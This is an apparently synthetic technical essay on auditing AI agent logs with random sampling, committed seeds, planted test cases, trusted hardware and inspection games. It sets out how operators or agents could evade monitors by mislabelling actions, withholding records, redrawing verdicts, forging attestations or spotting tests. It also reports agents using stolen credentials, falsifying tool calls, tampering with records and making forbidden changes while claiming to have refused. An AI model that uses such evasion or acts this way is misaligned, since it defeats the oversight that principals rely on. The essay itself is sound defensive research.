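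An operator can produce such labels on purpose. Changing an action's label from high-risk to low-risk makes its selection about 19 times less likely. An agent might get the same result by wording a command to look routine. If the monitor always reviews 200 high-risk actions, the operator can also hide harmful actions among them by labelling 5,000 harmless actions as high-risk, which lowers the review rate for that class from 20% to 3.3%. The rule should therefore fix the rate for each class rather than the number of reviews, and the operator should commit to each action's label as part of the list, before the seed exists. If software assigns the labels, the operator should also commit to the software, so that the principal can rerun it on the selected actions.

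No class should have a rate of zero. An earlier version of the PCAOB's sampling standard called for every item to have an opportunity to be selected. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, give a mathematical reason. In their method, a reviewer checks every AI decision with a confidence score below some threshold, and a random share γ of the others. When a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises, so the reviewer checks more decisions. They prove that the expected share of errors that escape review stays within

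(1/η + 1/γ) / n

of the chosen target, where η sets how quickly the threshold moves and n is the expected number of errors so far. This holds however bad the scores are, and even if the errors adapt to earlier reviews.

By the same formula, the guarantee weakens as the minimum spot-check rate falls. With a target of 10%, η = 0.1 and 20 errors a day, a rate of 1% guarantees that after 100 days the share is within 5.5 percentage points of the target. At 0.1%, the margin is about 50 points, which is too wide to be much use. Gibbs and colleagues assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake, and their method may require far more reviews than a principal can carry out.

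The random draw from the low-risk class also tests the labels. The monitor can label each selected action without seeing the operator's label, then compare the two. If it thinks 6 of the 200 low-risk actions were high-risk, about 570 of the 19,000 are probably mislabelled. If it finds none, the principal can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5%, or 285, are mislabelled. This test works well against careless labelling, but an operator that labels 20 high-risk actions as low-risk will escape it about 81% of the time.

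It is important to test labels on the day's own actions because software that worked well on earlier data may not work well on today's. In simulations reported in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), estimates that relied on 4,800 human labels from a separate calibration set had an average error of 0.077. When people labelled a random 12% of the agents' actual episodes to correct an automated judge, the average error fell to about 0.02.

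### Adding targeted reviews

Reviewers will also want to follow up on tips, odd patterns and high suspicion scores. They can't project the results from these hand-picked actions to the unreviewed ones, but the PCAOB's *AS 1105* lets financial auditors combine such picks with a random sample.

Targeted reviews help most when problems are rare. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if staff would fail a quarter of all comprehension audits, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If staff would fail only 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits, so Bodkin and colleagues recommend also choosing some audits based on signs of risk. In their scheme, auditors can drop a contribution they picked themselves if a first look suggests little risk, but they must carry out every randomly drawn audit, because otherwise the random sample would also depend on somebody's judgment.

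Replacing random reviews with targeted ones can make some kinds of harm harder to detect. Suppose the operator proposes 300 targeted reviews and 100 random ones instead of 400 random ones. This may well catch more harmful actions, but if the targeted reviews miss some kind of harm, only the random reviews can find it. Their chance of finding at least one of 20 such actions drops from 33% to under 10%. If they find none, that would rule out only totals of about 590 or more, instead of 150 or more.

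The targeted reviews therefore need their own budget and their own list. In Karamuk and colleagues' protocol, a data holder can reveal extra items but must mark them as voluntary, so nobody can mistake them for selected ones. The operator also shouldn't remove an action from the draw because somebody has already looked at it. The operator can, however, exclude a class that the monitor reviews in full, such as all payments above $10,000, if the operator fixed that class before the seed existed. The selection rule then treats it like any other class, with a rate of 100%.

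### Cuts to the review rate

The easiest way to weaken a draw is to make it smaller. The operator pays for the monitor's computing, and a budget cut looks less suspicious than a steered seed. If the rate fell from 2% to 0.2%, the monitor would review 40 actions a day and have a 4% chance of catching at least one of the 20 harmful ones. The seed, the list and the selection would still pass every check.

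Karamuk and colleagues include the rate, in parts per million, in the list that the data holder signs before the draw. If the operator signs for 20,000 parts per million (2%) but sends the monitor only 200 actions, the principal's own calculation will show that about 200 more are missing, and those count as failed. The commitment doesn't stop the operator from signing for 10,000 instead, but the principal can see that this is half of what the contract requires.

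Signing the rate in the evening is too late, though, because the operator already knows what happened that day. It could review 2% of actions on nine days and 0.2% on the one day it is worried about, and still report an average of 1.8%. The operator should commit to the rate for each class before the day's first action.

The operator could also thin out the sample after the draw, between the log and the monitor. OpenTelemetry handles this by storing a threshold with each record. If each record has a number from 0 to 99, a 2% rate keeps those numbered 98 and 99. A later component that cuts the rate to 1% keeps only those numbered 99 and has to write the new threshold into each one. No component may lower a threshold afterwards, since the records numbered 98 are already gone. This design assumes that the components cooperate, and a dishonest operator could write false thresholds. But a principal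 that knows every record's number and the committed rate can work out which records are missing.

Sometimes a reduction is reasonable. Suppose a large project makes the agents take 200,000 actions in a day. A 2% rate would require 4,000 reviews, and the monitor can manage only 1,000. If the operator keeps the rate and leaves 3,000 selected actions unreviewed, those are failures, so it would do better to agree a temporary rate of 0.5% with the principal. The record of that agreement should include:

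- the old and new rates for each class, and a minimum for each;
- the sequence number at which the new rate begins, which the agents must not have reached yet;
- the sequence number or time at which the old rate returns automatically;
- the reason, with figures such as the length of the review queue;
- the signatures of the people at the operator and the principal who agreed to it;
- the date and drand round of a later draw to make up the difference.

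The make-up draw is possible because threshold draws can be combined. Ottoboni and colleagues show that two independent rounds, at rates p and q, are equivalent to one round at 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). A second round at about 1.5% on the same closed list would raise the review rate from 0.5% back to 2%, with about 3,000 more reviews spread over the following weeks. The second round has to happen whatever the first finds. Otherwise, the operator could cancel it after a clean first round, making the emergency cut in the review rate permanent for those days.

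## Whether the selected actions were really reviewed

With a valid seed and a correct selection, the right 400 actions reach the monitor. The fifth premise is that the monitor reviewed every one of them, or that any action it didn't review counts as a failure. The sixth is that the monitor's sensitivity is known. An operator that can't influence the draw may still be able to lose awkward records, postpone the review, or pay for one too shallow to find anything.

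### Records the operator can't produce

Suppose the contract lets the operator excuse up to 5% of the selected actions as unavailable, since files do get lost. In the running example, this allows 20 excuses a day. The draw selects an average of 0.4 of the day's 20 harmful actions. Once the seed is public, an operator that knows which actions are harmful can see which of them were selected, report those records as corrupted, and hand over the rest. Even if the draw selected all 20, the operator could excuse them all, so the chance of detection falls from 33% to zero. With 700 harmful actions, 20 excuses would still be enough on about 19 days out of 20.

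Accidental losses do far less damage. If 5% of the records went missing at random, the chance of catching at least one harmful action would fall only from 33% to 32%. But the principal sees 20 missing records either way and can't tell whether the loss was accidental, so it has to count every selected action that the operator can't open as harmful. On a day with 20 missing records and 380 clean reviews, the principal could then rule out only totals of about 1,400 or more harmful actions, instead of 150 or more. This rule also penalizes an honest operator whose disk fails, but backups to prevent such losses cost little.

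The PCAOB's sampling standard has a similar rule. When auditors test whether a company follows its own procedures, such as having a manager approve every payment, they should ordinarily count a selected item as a deviation if they can't test it. In the standard's example, a sample of 60 items with no deviations is enough to accept that the deviation rate is below 5%, but two deviations are too many. Two missing approval forms could therefore be enough to fail the test. The standard is more flexible when auditors check amounts of money. They can leave missing items unexamined if their conclusion would hold even if all of those items were wrong. Otherwise, they should look for other evidence. They should also consider whether the reasons the items are missing suggest fraud or cast doubt on management's integrity.

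Other evidence can help when an agent's log entry is lost, too. For example, a mail gateway's copy of a message may show what the agent did. But the operator shouldn't replace the missing action with a newly drawn one, because the sample would then look complete even if a harmful action was missing.

A late review can be almost as useful to the operator as a missing one, because a finding that arrives after a model's release can no longer prevent it. *Seal, Then Sample* warns that a provider may refuse to answer once it has seen an unfavourable selection. It suggests recording missed deadlines and leaves the penalty to whoever runs the system. For an agent log, it makes sense to set two deadlines. The first, for opening all 400 records, can be within minutes of the draw because the operator can automate this step, and it leaves no time to consider which records to withhold. The second, for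 the monitor's verdicts, may need to allow a day or more, and a verdict that misses it counts as a failure.

### Evidence that a review took place

Recomputing a draw doesn't show which records anyone examined, so election audits need observers. Ottoboni and colleagues note that stamping each ballot with a number would make the observers' job easier, though it might compromise vote secrecy. If polling places carry out the audit at the same time, no single observer can watch all of it.

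Agent logs are easier in one respect, because every action already has a number and a commitment. The opening proves that the record the operator handed over is the selected one. It doesn't prove that anyone read it, and a principal can't watch 400 reviews. It can instead ask the monitor for a signed record of each review, containing:

- the action's number and commitment;
- a hash of the exact input, including the instructions and any surrounding log entries;
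- the version and settings of the AI model, or the identity of the human reviewer;
- the computing used, such as the length of the model's reasoning;
- the verdict, with a sentence describing what the action did;
- the time.

The monitor keeps the inputs themselves so that the principal can ask for them, because an operator can weaken a review without changing the model. If the operator cuts a long script to its last 20 lines, the monitor may truthfully report that it saw nothing wrong. Changing the instructions from "report anything suspicious" to "report only clear violations" may have the same effect. When Wijk and colleagues had an AI model search the Hugging Face transcripts for agents interested in tampering with their own records, it found such interest in at least 20% of them. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also covered some other kinds of tampering, had put the figure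 at around 50%.

Software can sign 400 verdicts of "harmless" in under a second without reading anything. The principal should therefore review some of the actions again, choosing them at random after the monitor has signed all its verdicts. If the monitor had the list of chosen actions beforehand, it could review only those carefully.

Comparing verdicts isn't enough to show that the monitor read the actions, because nearly all of them are harmless. If the principal reviewed 40 of the 400 actions, those 40 would include a harmful one only about one day in 25. On most days, a monitor that had read nothing and called every action harmless would agree with the principal every time. Checking the monitor's descriptions of the actions is more useful. If the monitor had invented 40 of its 400 descriptions, the principal's 40 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

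If the principal has access to the monitor's model, it can also rerun the model on the same input. The text may differ even if everyone is honest. In a test in *Seal, Then Sample*, 4 of 20 repeated runs of a small model on the same input gave different output on a graphics chip. The principal should therefore look for verdicts that differ more often than usual.

Variation between runs also gives the operator a new way to redraw. Suppose the monitor flags a harmful action in 80% of runs. If the operator runs it five times and keeps the most lenient verdict, the action has a 67% chance of passing as clean. The monitor should send each verdict directly to the principal, and only the first verdict for each action should count.

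### Trusted hardware

A cheap model can write passable descriptions, so the principal may want proof of which model did the reviewing. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read or alter. The hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about what ran inside:

1. As a program loads, the hardware computes a hash of its code.
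2. The program processes an input and produces an output.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the hash of the code and a hash of the input and output.
4. The principal checks the signature and compares the code's hash with one it computed from the published code.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used this on Amazon's cloud to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a guardrail, a program that screens what an agent does or writes, without the developer having to reveal the agent itself. The researchers then tried to cheat by changing a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the attestation, or the answer. The check caught all 210 attempts. The protected system was 34% slower on average and needed a machine that cost about 18 times as much, though still only 19 cents an hour.

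A monitor could use the same method, but an attestation covers only the program inside the protected area. In these experiments, that program sent its requests to AI models on other companies' servers. The attestation showed that the program had requested a verdict from a particular service, but the user had to trust the service to run the right model. To attest the model as well, the operator would have to run it on protected hardware.

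Jin and colleagues also stress that their proof does not establish safety. One guardrail they tested recognised only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. An attestation would have been equally valid for the harmful content it missed. Because users need to see the guardrail's code, a dishonest developer can also study the code to find inputs that get past the guardrail.

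An attestation from a data centre that the operator controls is weak evidence. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract the key behind Intel's attestations, using equipment that costs under $1,000. They could then forge attestations for programs that ran with no protection, and pass the attestation check for Nvidia's AI chips in the same way. Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside what their products protect against. It would be better to run the monitor in a cloud whose owner has no stake in the result.

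### Proofs of inference

Cryptographic proofs can show which model ran without relying on special hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It then proves that a particular output came from those weights and a particular input. A full proof covers every step of the computation, which makes it slow to produce. For language models with up to 13 billion weights, one system takes around 15 minutes per proof, so 400 reviews would take about 100 hours on one machine.

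Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, get this down to milliseconds by checking only a random sample of the steps. A neural network computes its output in layers. Each value in a layer comes from values in the layer before:

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i),

where a_j is the new value, the a_i are the earlier values, the w_ij are the weights and φ is a fixed function. Suppose φ turns negative numbers into zero, the earlier values are 2 and 3, and the weights are 4 and −1. The new value is then 8 − 3 = 5. If the provider used a cheaper model with weights of 3 and −1, it would get 3 instead, and the check against the published weights would fail.

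The provider commits to all these values in a Merkle tree before it knows which ones the verifier will check. The verifier picks one output value at random and checks it against the values it came from. It then picks one of those at random and repeats the process until it reaches the input. The researchers considered checking only a single random value, but models that give different answers often differ only in their later layers, so such a check would often pass.

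In tests on an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, this method caught every substitution of a model that behaved very differently, and several attempts to forge the intermediate values failed. The main guarantee covers such substitutions, which Anchuri and colleagues call using an "other model". The method would be suited to catching an operator that routinely replaces the agreed monitor with a cheaper and much worse one, because the principal could check many reviews.

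The method is much less reassuring if the operator wants to change one verdict from "harmful" to "harmless". For language models, the researchers left protection against arbitrary cheating as an open problem, because a provider can alter the output in subtle ways that checking random paths is unlikely to catch. They say their analysis extends to such cheating for models with only two possible outputs. A monitor that answers only yes or no may therefore be easier to verify than one that writes a report, but it would also give the principal less to check in a second review. The method also reveals some of the model's internal values, which a company may not want to show an outsider.

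*Seal, Then Sample* instead divides the computation into chunks and fully proves only a random few. For one answer from the 70-billion-weight model Llama 2, it proved the first and last chunks and three of the 161 in between. A single bad chunk among those 161 would be caught only 1.9% of the time. Catching a repeated fault of this kind with 95% probability would take 160 independent audits. The answer and its proof took nearly 14 hours to compute, so for now this approach is too slow for a monitor that reviews 400 actions a day with a model of that size.

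Neither method shows how much computing the provider used, so the computing figure in the signed record still needs separate evidence. *Seal, Then Sample* also points out that a commitment identifies a set of weights, not a product name. The operator could commit to a poor model, call it by a good model's name, and prove every day that the poor model ran. To rule this out, the principal has to test the committed model.

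### Errors by AI reviewers

The PCAOB's standard acknowledges that auditors may fail to recognise an error in a document they have examined, and that examining every document wouldn't prevent this. It says that good planning and supervision can make the risk negligible, and the formula in its appendix assumes the risk is negligible. There is little basis for making the same assumption about AI reviewers.

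In the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, one of the best-documented examples, Wijk and colleagues used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of words long. The agents used about $400,000 of computing and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Checking the agents' work by hand was difficult because messages and snippets of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context.

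The AI analysts were also lenient. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a harmless-sounding description. The agent had received approval on the message board from the other agents taking part in the attack. The first AI analyst didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the transcript, it said the first may have overstated the problem because the agent had received approval.

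GPT-5.6 Sol had itself been one of the attacking models, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no specific sign that it lied in its analysis, but they could not rule this out and weren't confident they would have noticed.

The AI search that turned up the 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls missed several other cases that the investigators found, including one involving the agent that had started the message board. These misses give a partial measure of the search's sensitivity. The investigators attribute them mainly to the complexity of the falsification, much of which happened in background processes.

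These errors came from a harder job than judging one action at a time, and newer models may well do better. The investigators also thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, although nobody could have read that much in six days. None of this shows how often a particular monitor will miss a harmful action, so a principal has to measure that.

### Planted test cases

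The principal can measure the monitor's sensitivity directly by planting actions it knows to be harmful and counting how many the monitor recognises. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the chance that a draw selects a bad item, and note that this is the chance of detecting one only if the reviewer recognises the defect or a missing record counts as a failure. The results from planted actions show how much the chance of selection differs from the chance of detection.

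A few planted cases aren't enough to establish the monitor's sensitivity. If it recognises 10 out of 10, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. If it recognises 60 out of 60, the principal can conclude with the same confidence that its sensitivity is above 95%. At five planted cases a day, reaching 60 would take twelve days, and the count should start again whenever the operator changes the monitor's model or instructions. The principal also has to track false alarms, since a monitor that flagged everything would recognise every planted case.

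The results are invalid if the operator can recognise the planted cases. It could send those to its best model and everything else to a cheap one. The principal would then measure a sensitivity of nearly 100%, even if the cheap model missed nine out of ten real harmful actions.

Something similar happened in airport security, where undercover testers try to get guns and fake bombs past screeners. In April 2006, an employee of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, emailed airport security officials across the country about an undercover test. According to Fox News' *TSA Denies Tipping Off Airport Security Screeners About Covert Tests*, the agency's head said the email was a warning that terrorists might be posing as transportation officials. But Nextgov's *Report concludes internal e-mail compromised airport security test* (2009) says the Homeland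 Security Department's inspector general found that an official's email had alerted screeners and compromised the testing. Even if the agency's explanation was true, the test was spoiled. An AI company's security staff could make the same mistake by warning colleagues about a strange account that turns out to belong to the principal.

It also matters who runs the tests. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, examined covert testing by two TSA offices. A separate inspection office produced generally sound results, but the office in charge of screening operations couldn't ensure the quality of its own, which included tests run by airport staff. To check those, GAO compared airport staff's results with headquarters staff's results on the same tests, about 15,600 in all. The TSA had already begun moving all the testing to the inspection office. By the same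 reasoning, the principal should plant the cases in an AI audit, and the operator shouldn't choose or deliver them.

This is difficult, because the operator has the log. If the principal adds five invented actions to the 400 on their way to the monitor, the operator can spot them immediately by looking for actions that its agents never took. There are two ways around this:

- The principal can send the mixed list, encrypted, to a monitor on hardware that the operator can't read. This gives it a result for every planted case, but it relies on the protections described above.
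- It can plant the cases earlier, by having an agent under an ordinary account do something harmful-looking, such as copying a file of fake passwords. The log then treats the action like any other. But at a 2% review rate, the monitor would review only one in 50 of these, so getting 60 results would take about 3,000 planted actions.

In either case, the principal should commit to its list of planted cases beforehand and open the commitment once the monitor has signed its verdicts, so that the operator can confirm the principal didn't invent a missed case afterwards. The cases must also be new each time and resemble the day's real work, because a monitor or operator could learn to recognise old ones.

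Planted cases measure a monitor's sensitivity only to the kinds of harm the principal thought to plant. A monitor might recognise nearly every stolen password file but hardly any falsified tool calls, and a single average would hide this. The principal should report a separate figure for each kind of harm. Later tests should also include real cases that the monitor missed, changed enough that nobody can look them up.

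## What a clean sample says about the unreviewed actions

Planted test cases let the principal estimate the monitor's sensitivity, the last of the six premises. If all six hold, the principal can calculate what 400 clean reviews imply about the rest of the day's 20,000 actions. The first step is to assume that a given number of actions were harmful and calculate how likely the monitor would be to catch at least one.

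### The chance of catching a harmful action

Let N be the number of actions in the log, m the number the draw selects and k the number that are harmful. A draw of fixed size finds nothing if all m selected actions come from the N − k harmless ones. The chance of selecting at least one harmful action is therefore

P = 1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 10 actions are harmful and the draw selects 3, there are 56 ways to choose three harmless actions and 120 ways to choose any three. The chance of missing both harmful actions is 56/120, or 47%, so P is 53%.

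A simpler formula is nearly as good for a long log. Each harmful action escapes the draw with probability 1 − p, where p = m/N is the review rate, so

P ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For the short list of ten, the simpler formula gives 51% instead of the exact 53%. For the day with 20 harmful actions among 20,000, it gives 33.24% instead of 33.25%. The simpler formula is exact for a threshold rule.

A monitor with sensitivity s catches a harmful action only if the draw selects it and the review recognises it, which happens with probability ps. The formula becomes

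P ≈ 1 − (1 − ps)^k.

| Harmful actions among 20,000 | Chance of catching at least one at a 2% rate, s = 1 | The same, s = 0.7 | Reviews needed for a 95% chance, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.4% | 19,000 |
| 5 | 10% | 7% | About 9,000 |
| 20 | 33% | 25% | About 2,800 |
| 200 | 98% | 94% | About 300 |

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 20 harmful actions, the principal needs to review about 14% of actions, seven times the rate in the example. With a sensitivity of 0.7, it needs to review about 20%.

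The formula with s assumes that the monitor's misses are independent of one another. Suppose the monitor always detects seven kinds of harm out of ten and never detects the other three. Its average sensitivity is still 0.7. But if 200 harmful actions are all of one kind, and that kind is equally likely to be any of the ten, the chance of catching at least one falls from 94% to 69%. If the monitor never detects that kind, reviewing more actions will not catch any of them.

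### Working back from a clean sample

Now suppose the monitor reviews 400 actions and finds nothing. To get a bound at 95% confidence, the principal looks for the smallest share of harmful actions, f, that would produce a clean sample at most 5% of the time:

(1 − f)^400 ≤ 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f when f is small. The condition therefore becomes 400f ≥ 3, which gives f ≥ 0.75%. In general, m clean reviews rule out a share of about 3/m or more. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, call this the rule of three and recommend it to election officials as a first estimate. They also give a more accurate formula for the smallest number of bad items that a clean sample rules out:

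b ≈ (N − (m − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/m)).

In the running example, b is 148, while the rule of three gives 150. A day with 147 harmful actions, seven times as many as in the running example, would still be consistent with the clean sample.

The 95% describes how often the method works. It is not the probability that this day had fewer than 148 harmful actions, because that probability also depends on what the principal believed beforehand. Suppose half of all days have 150 harmful actions and the other half have none. A clean sample then reduces the chance that today is a bad day from 50% to about 5%. If nine days in ten are bad, it reduces the chance only from 90% to about 30%.

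Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, they should also ask how thoroughly the trial checked for side effects. An agent audit can account for this by dividing the bound by the monitor's sensitivity, s. With s = 0.7, the bound rises from about 150 to about 210, and it now includes harmful actions that the monitor read and passed. If the monitor recognised 60 out of 60 planted cases, the principal knows only that s is at least 95%, and the bound is about 158. This bound combines two 95% confidence statements, so the principal can be only 90% confident in it.

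The calculation is still useful when the sample contains a harmful action. With one harmful action in a sample of 400, the principal can rule out a total of about 235 or more. This bound is weaker than the one from a clean sample, but the principal has also learned of a real incident to investigate.

Aslam and colleagues criticise laws that require officials to check a fixed percentage of precincts, such as California's 1%. By the rule of three, a 1% check is enough only if at least 300 precincts are corrupted. Similarly, when a 2% audit of agent actions finds no harm, the upper bound on the number of harmful actions stays near 3/0.02, or 150, however long the log is. If a company's agents take two million actions a day, there could still be nearly 150 harmful ones after a clean 2% review, though these would be a tiny share of the total. In a small project with 500 actions, there could be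 128 after ten clean reviews, about a quarter of the total. A contract should therefore state the number or share of harmful actions that the audit has to detect, and set the review rate accordingly.

### Weighting by the review rate

The bound of 148 applies when every action had the same chance of review. If review rates differ between classes of action, the principal has to weight each finding by the inverse of its class's review rate. Suppose the monitor reviews 200 of the day's 1,000 high-risk actions and 200 of its 19,000 low-risk ones, and finds four harmful actions in the first class and one in the second. Each high-risk finding represents 5 actions, because the draw selected one in five, and the low-risk finding represents 95. The estimated total is 4 × 5 + 1 × 95, or 115. Without weights, the estimate from five findings in 400 reviews would be 250.

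This works because an action with a 20% chance of selection contributes 5 to the estimate one time in five and nothing otherwise, so it contributes exactly 1 on average. The same is true of every other action whose chance of selection is known and above zero. *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Li and Kanoulas, 2020) applies unbiased estimation to searches through large document collections. Its method estimates how many relevant documents remain unfound, using sampling probabilities that change as the search proceeds.

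An estimate that is right on average can still be far off on a particular day. If the draw had missed the one low-risk action, the estimate would have been 20 instead of 115. If the samples from both classes are clean, all the harmful actions could still be in the low-risk class, so the principal can rule out only totals of about 280 or more harmful actions. Sampling risky actions at a higher rate usually catches more harm but weakens the worst-case bound.

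### A month of clean samples

The longer misconduct continues, the more likely daily sampling is to select a harmful action. If an operator's agents take 20 harmful actions every day, eight days of sampling have a 96% chance of selecting at least one. If they take only one a day, it takes about 149 days to reach a 95% chance. A harmful action that happens once has a 2% chance of being reviewed on the day it happens, and later samples don't improve this because the action isn't in the later logs.

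The principal can also pool clean samples to bound the number of harmful actions over a longer period. In a year, the agents in the example take 7.3 million actions and the monitor reviews 146,000. If all the reviews are clean, the principal can say with 95% confidence that there were fewer than about 150 harmful actions that year, or less than one in 48,000. This is a much stronger result than a single day's, but it requires the premises, including the measured sensitivity, to hold all year.

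The result of a clean sample also applies only to past actions. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) had nine AI models repeat 20 customer-service and IT tasks, 2,128 runs in all, and compared the database before and after each run. One task required a board's approval before an irreversible change, and Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, made the change without approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single test run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and it would take about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. No model did damage on every run of any task.

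Khurdi tested the models at only one randomness setting, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems. But the results give a reason to keep sampling an agent's work even after it has done the same job safely many times. Khurdi also found that models from one family sometimes made the forbidden change while stating that they had refused. A monitor that relied on the agent's account would have marked those runs clean, even if the draw had selected them.

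### Rare and catastrophic actions

Random sampling seems poorly suited to disasters that take only one action, such as an agent copying a model's weights to an outside server. At a 2% sampling rate, there is a 98% chance that the action won't be selected for review. Even if it is selected, the weights may already be on the outside server by the time someone reviews it.

Election audits avoid this problem because an attacker usually has to corrupt many precincts to change the result, whereas an agent has no similar minimum number of bad actions it must take to cause harm. In an example from Aslam and colleagues, a candidate wins by 1% in a county of 400 precincts. If an attacker alters at most 20% of the votes in any precinct, reversing the result means corrupting at least 10 precincts, and checking 103 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

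Evidence from two different fields supports aiming reviews at likely problems. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, used software rules to choose which agent actions an AI auditor examined. On 149 test runs, 81 of them unsafe, the auditor caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs when it examined every action. With the rules and instructions tuned alongside them, it examined about 29% as many actions and caught 72.8%. If each unsafe run contained one telltale action, a random selection of the same size would have caught about 23%.

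Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at some industrial plants (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random, and the plants' compliance improved only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues concluded from simulations based on the experiment that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

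But both studies also show why targeting needs a check. The Indian regulator had poor information about pollution, despite its success at targeting. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the auditor missed ten unsafe runs that it caught when it examined every action. In five of those, the rules had skipped the action that revealed the problem, such as a software upgrade or a browser click that the log recorded only as a number. In the other five, the auditor saw the relevant actions but judged them too mildly. The system had caught 95% of the unsafe runs used to tune it, which considerably overstated its performance on new ones.

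A random sample of the actions that targeting passed over can reveal such misses. US lawyers call the equivalent an elusion test. The law firm Sidley describes a patent case about a neck-worn cooling fan in which the parties disputed whether the plaintiff had handed over all the relevant emails. An order required the plaintiff to review a random sample of the documents its search had left out or it had judged irrelevant. The share of relevant documents in such a sample gives an estimate of how many remain among the discarded documents, according to ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*.

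Suppose that each day a monitor reviews the 400 most suspicious actions in an agent's log and a random 400 of the other 19,600. If two actions in the random sample are harmful, targeting probably missed about 98. If none is harmful, the principal can rule out about 147 or more misses. One clean day is still weak evidence that the targeting works, because if the targeted reviews found three harmful actions, those might be only 2% of the total. If every day of a year went the same way, the targeted reviews would have found 1,095 harmful actions and missed at most about 147 over the whole year, so the principal could conclude that targeting finds at least 88% of the harm that the monitor can recognise. Random sampling is therefore a good check on a targeted monitor's persistent blind spots, but it takes many days of samples.

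Random review also means that neither the operator nor its agents can be sure an action will go unreviewed. An agent can avoid targeted review by keeping its suspicion score low, but it can't lower the 2% chance that any given action is randomly selected. If its plan takes 100 steps, each of which a reviewer would recognise as harmful, there is an 87% chance that at least one is selected.

Random sampling is still a poor defence against a single catastrophic action. At a 2% sampling rate, one such action has a 98% chance of going unreviewed, which may be good enough for an agent that needs to succeed only once. The operator should block actions such as exporting model weights by default, require approval for them, or have the monitor review every one before it runs. Random sampling can then help find dangerous actions that the software failed to put in that class.

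### The penalty needed to deter cheating

Even a small chance of detection can prevent misconduct if the penalty is large enough. Suppose someone at the operator discovers at noon that an agent has deleted the results of a safety test. The operator can report this, or stay silent and hope that the evening's draw misses the action. Silence gains it an amount G if the draw misses, and costs it R if the monitor finds the action. On average, silence is worth

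(1 − p)G − pR.

An operator that cares only about its average result has no reason to stay silent if this is zero or less, which means

p ≥ G / (G + R).

Karamuk and colleagues use this rule to calculate that a 10% chance of detection requires a penalty of at least nine times the gain, and a 5% chance requires at least 19 times. At the running example's 2%, the penalty has to be at least 49 times the gain, or about 70 times if the monitor's sensitivity is 0.7. If the operator can secretly redraw the sample, no realistic penalty will deter it from hiding a single action.

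These multiples may exceed what a contract allows. If the contract caps the penalty at $10 million, a 2% review rate deters only cheating that gains the operator less than about $204,000, and delaying a major model release could easily cost the operator more than that. The principal can raise the review rate for the actions that would be most profitable to hide. Under the same cap, deterring the operator from hiding an action takes a review rate of about 9% if hiding it is worth $1 million, and 0.1% if it is worth $10,000.

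### Inspection games

The formula treats the review rate as fixed, but inspectors may change their behaviour too. Game theorists have studied this problem since they began working on arms control in the 1960s. They model it as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break the rules and wants to hide it. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Chapter 51 Inspection games*, survey applications to arms control, accounting and environmental surveillance.

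Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses ticket checks on Munich's public transport as an example. If a ticket costs 3 euros and the fine is 60, a fare dodger breaks even when inspectors check one passenger in 20. But if everyone paid, the checks would waste money and the inspectors would want to stop, which would make fare dodging worthwhile again. In the game's equilibrium, some passengers therefore always dodge, just enough for the fines to cover the cost of the checks.

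The inspector can do better by announcing a strategy and committing to it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. In Avenhaus's model of arms control with false alarms, states break the treaty some of the time if the inspector can't commit. If the inspector commits to a suitable strategy, complying becomes a best response for the state. A published review rate with a checkable random draw is this kind of commitment, because the operator knows that neither the monitor nor the principal can quietly stop reviewing after a long run of clean samples.

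False alarms penalise honest parties, so deterrence requires a higher chance of detection. In Avenhaus's model, the required chance rises from G/(G + R) to (G + F)/(G + R), where F is the average loss an honest party suffers from false alarms. If the penalty R is 49 times the gain G, and F is half of G, the required chance rises from 2% to 3%. An audit that counts every lost file as a harmful action has to allow for this increase.

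Munich's figures roughly matched the formula for the best rate of checks, but in 1997 the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because the checks weren't truly random, and habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets. Agents that can tell which of their actions are under review have the same advantage.

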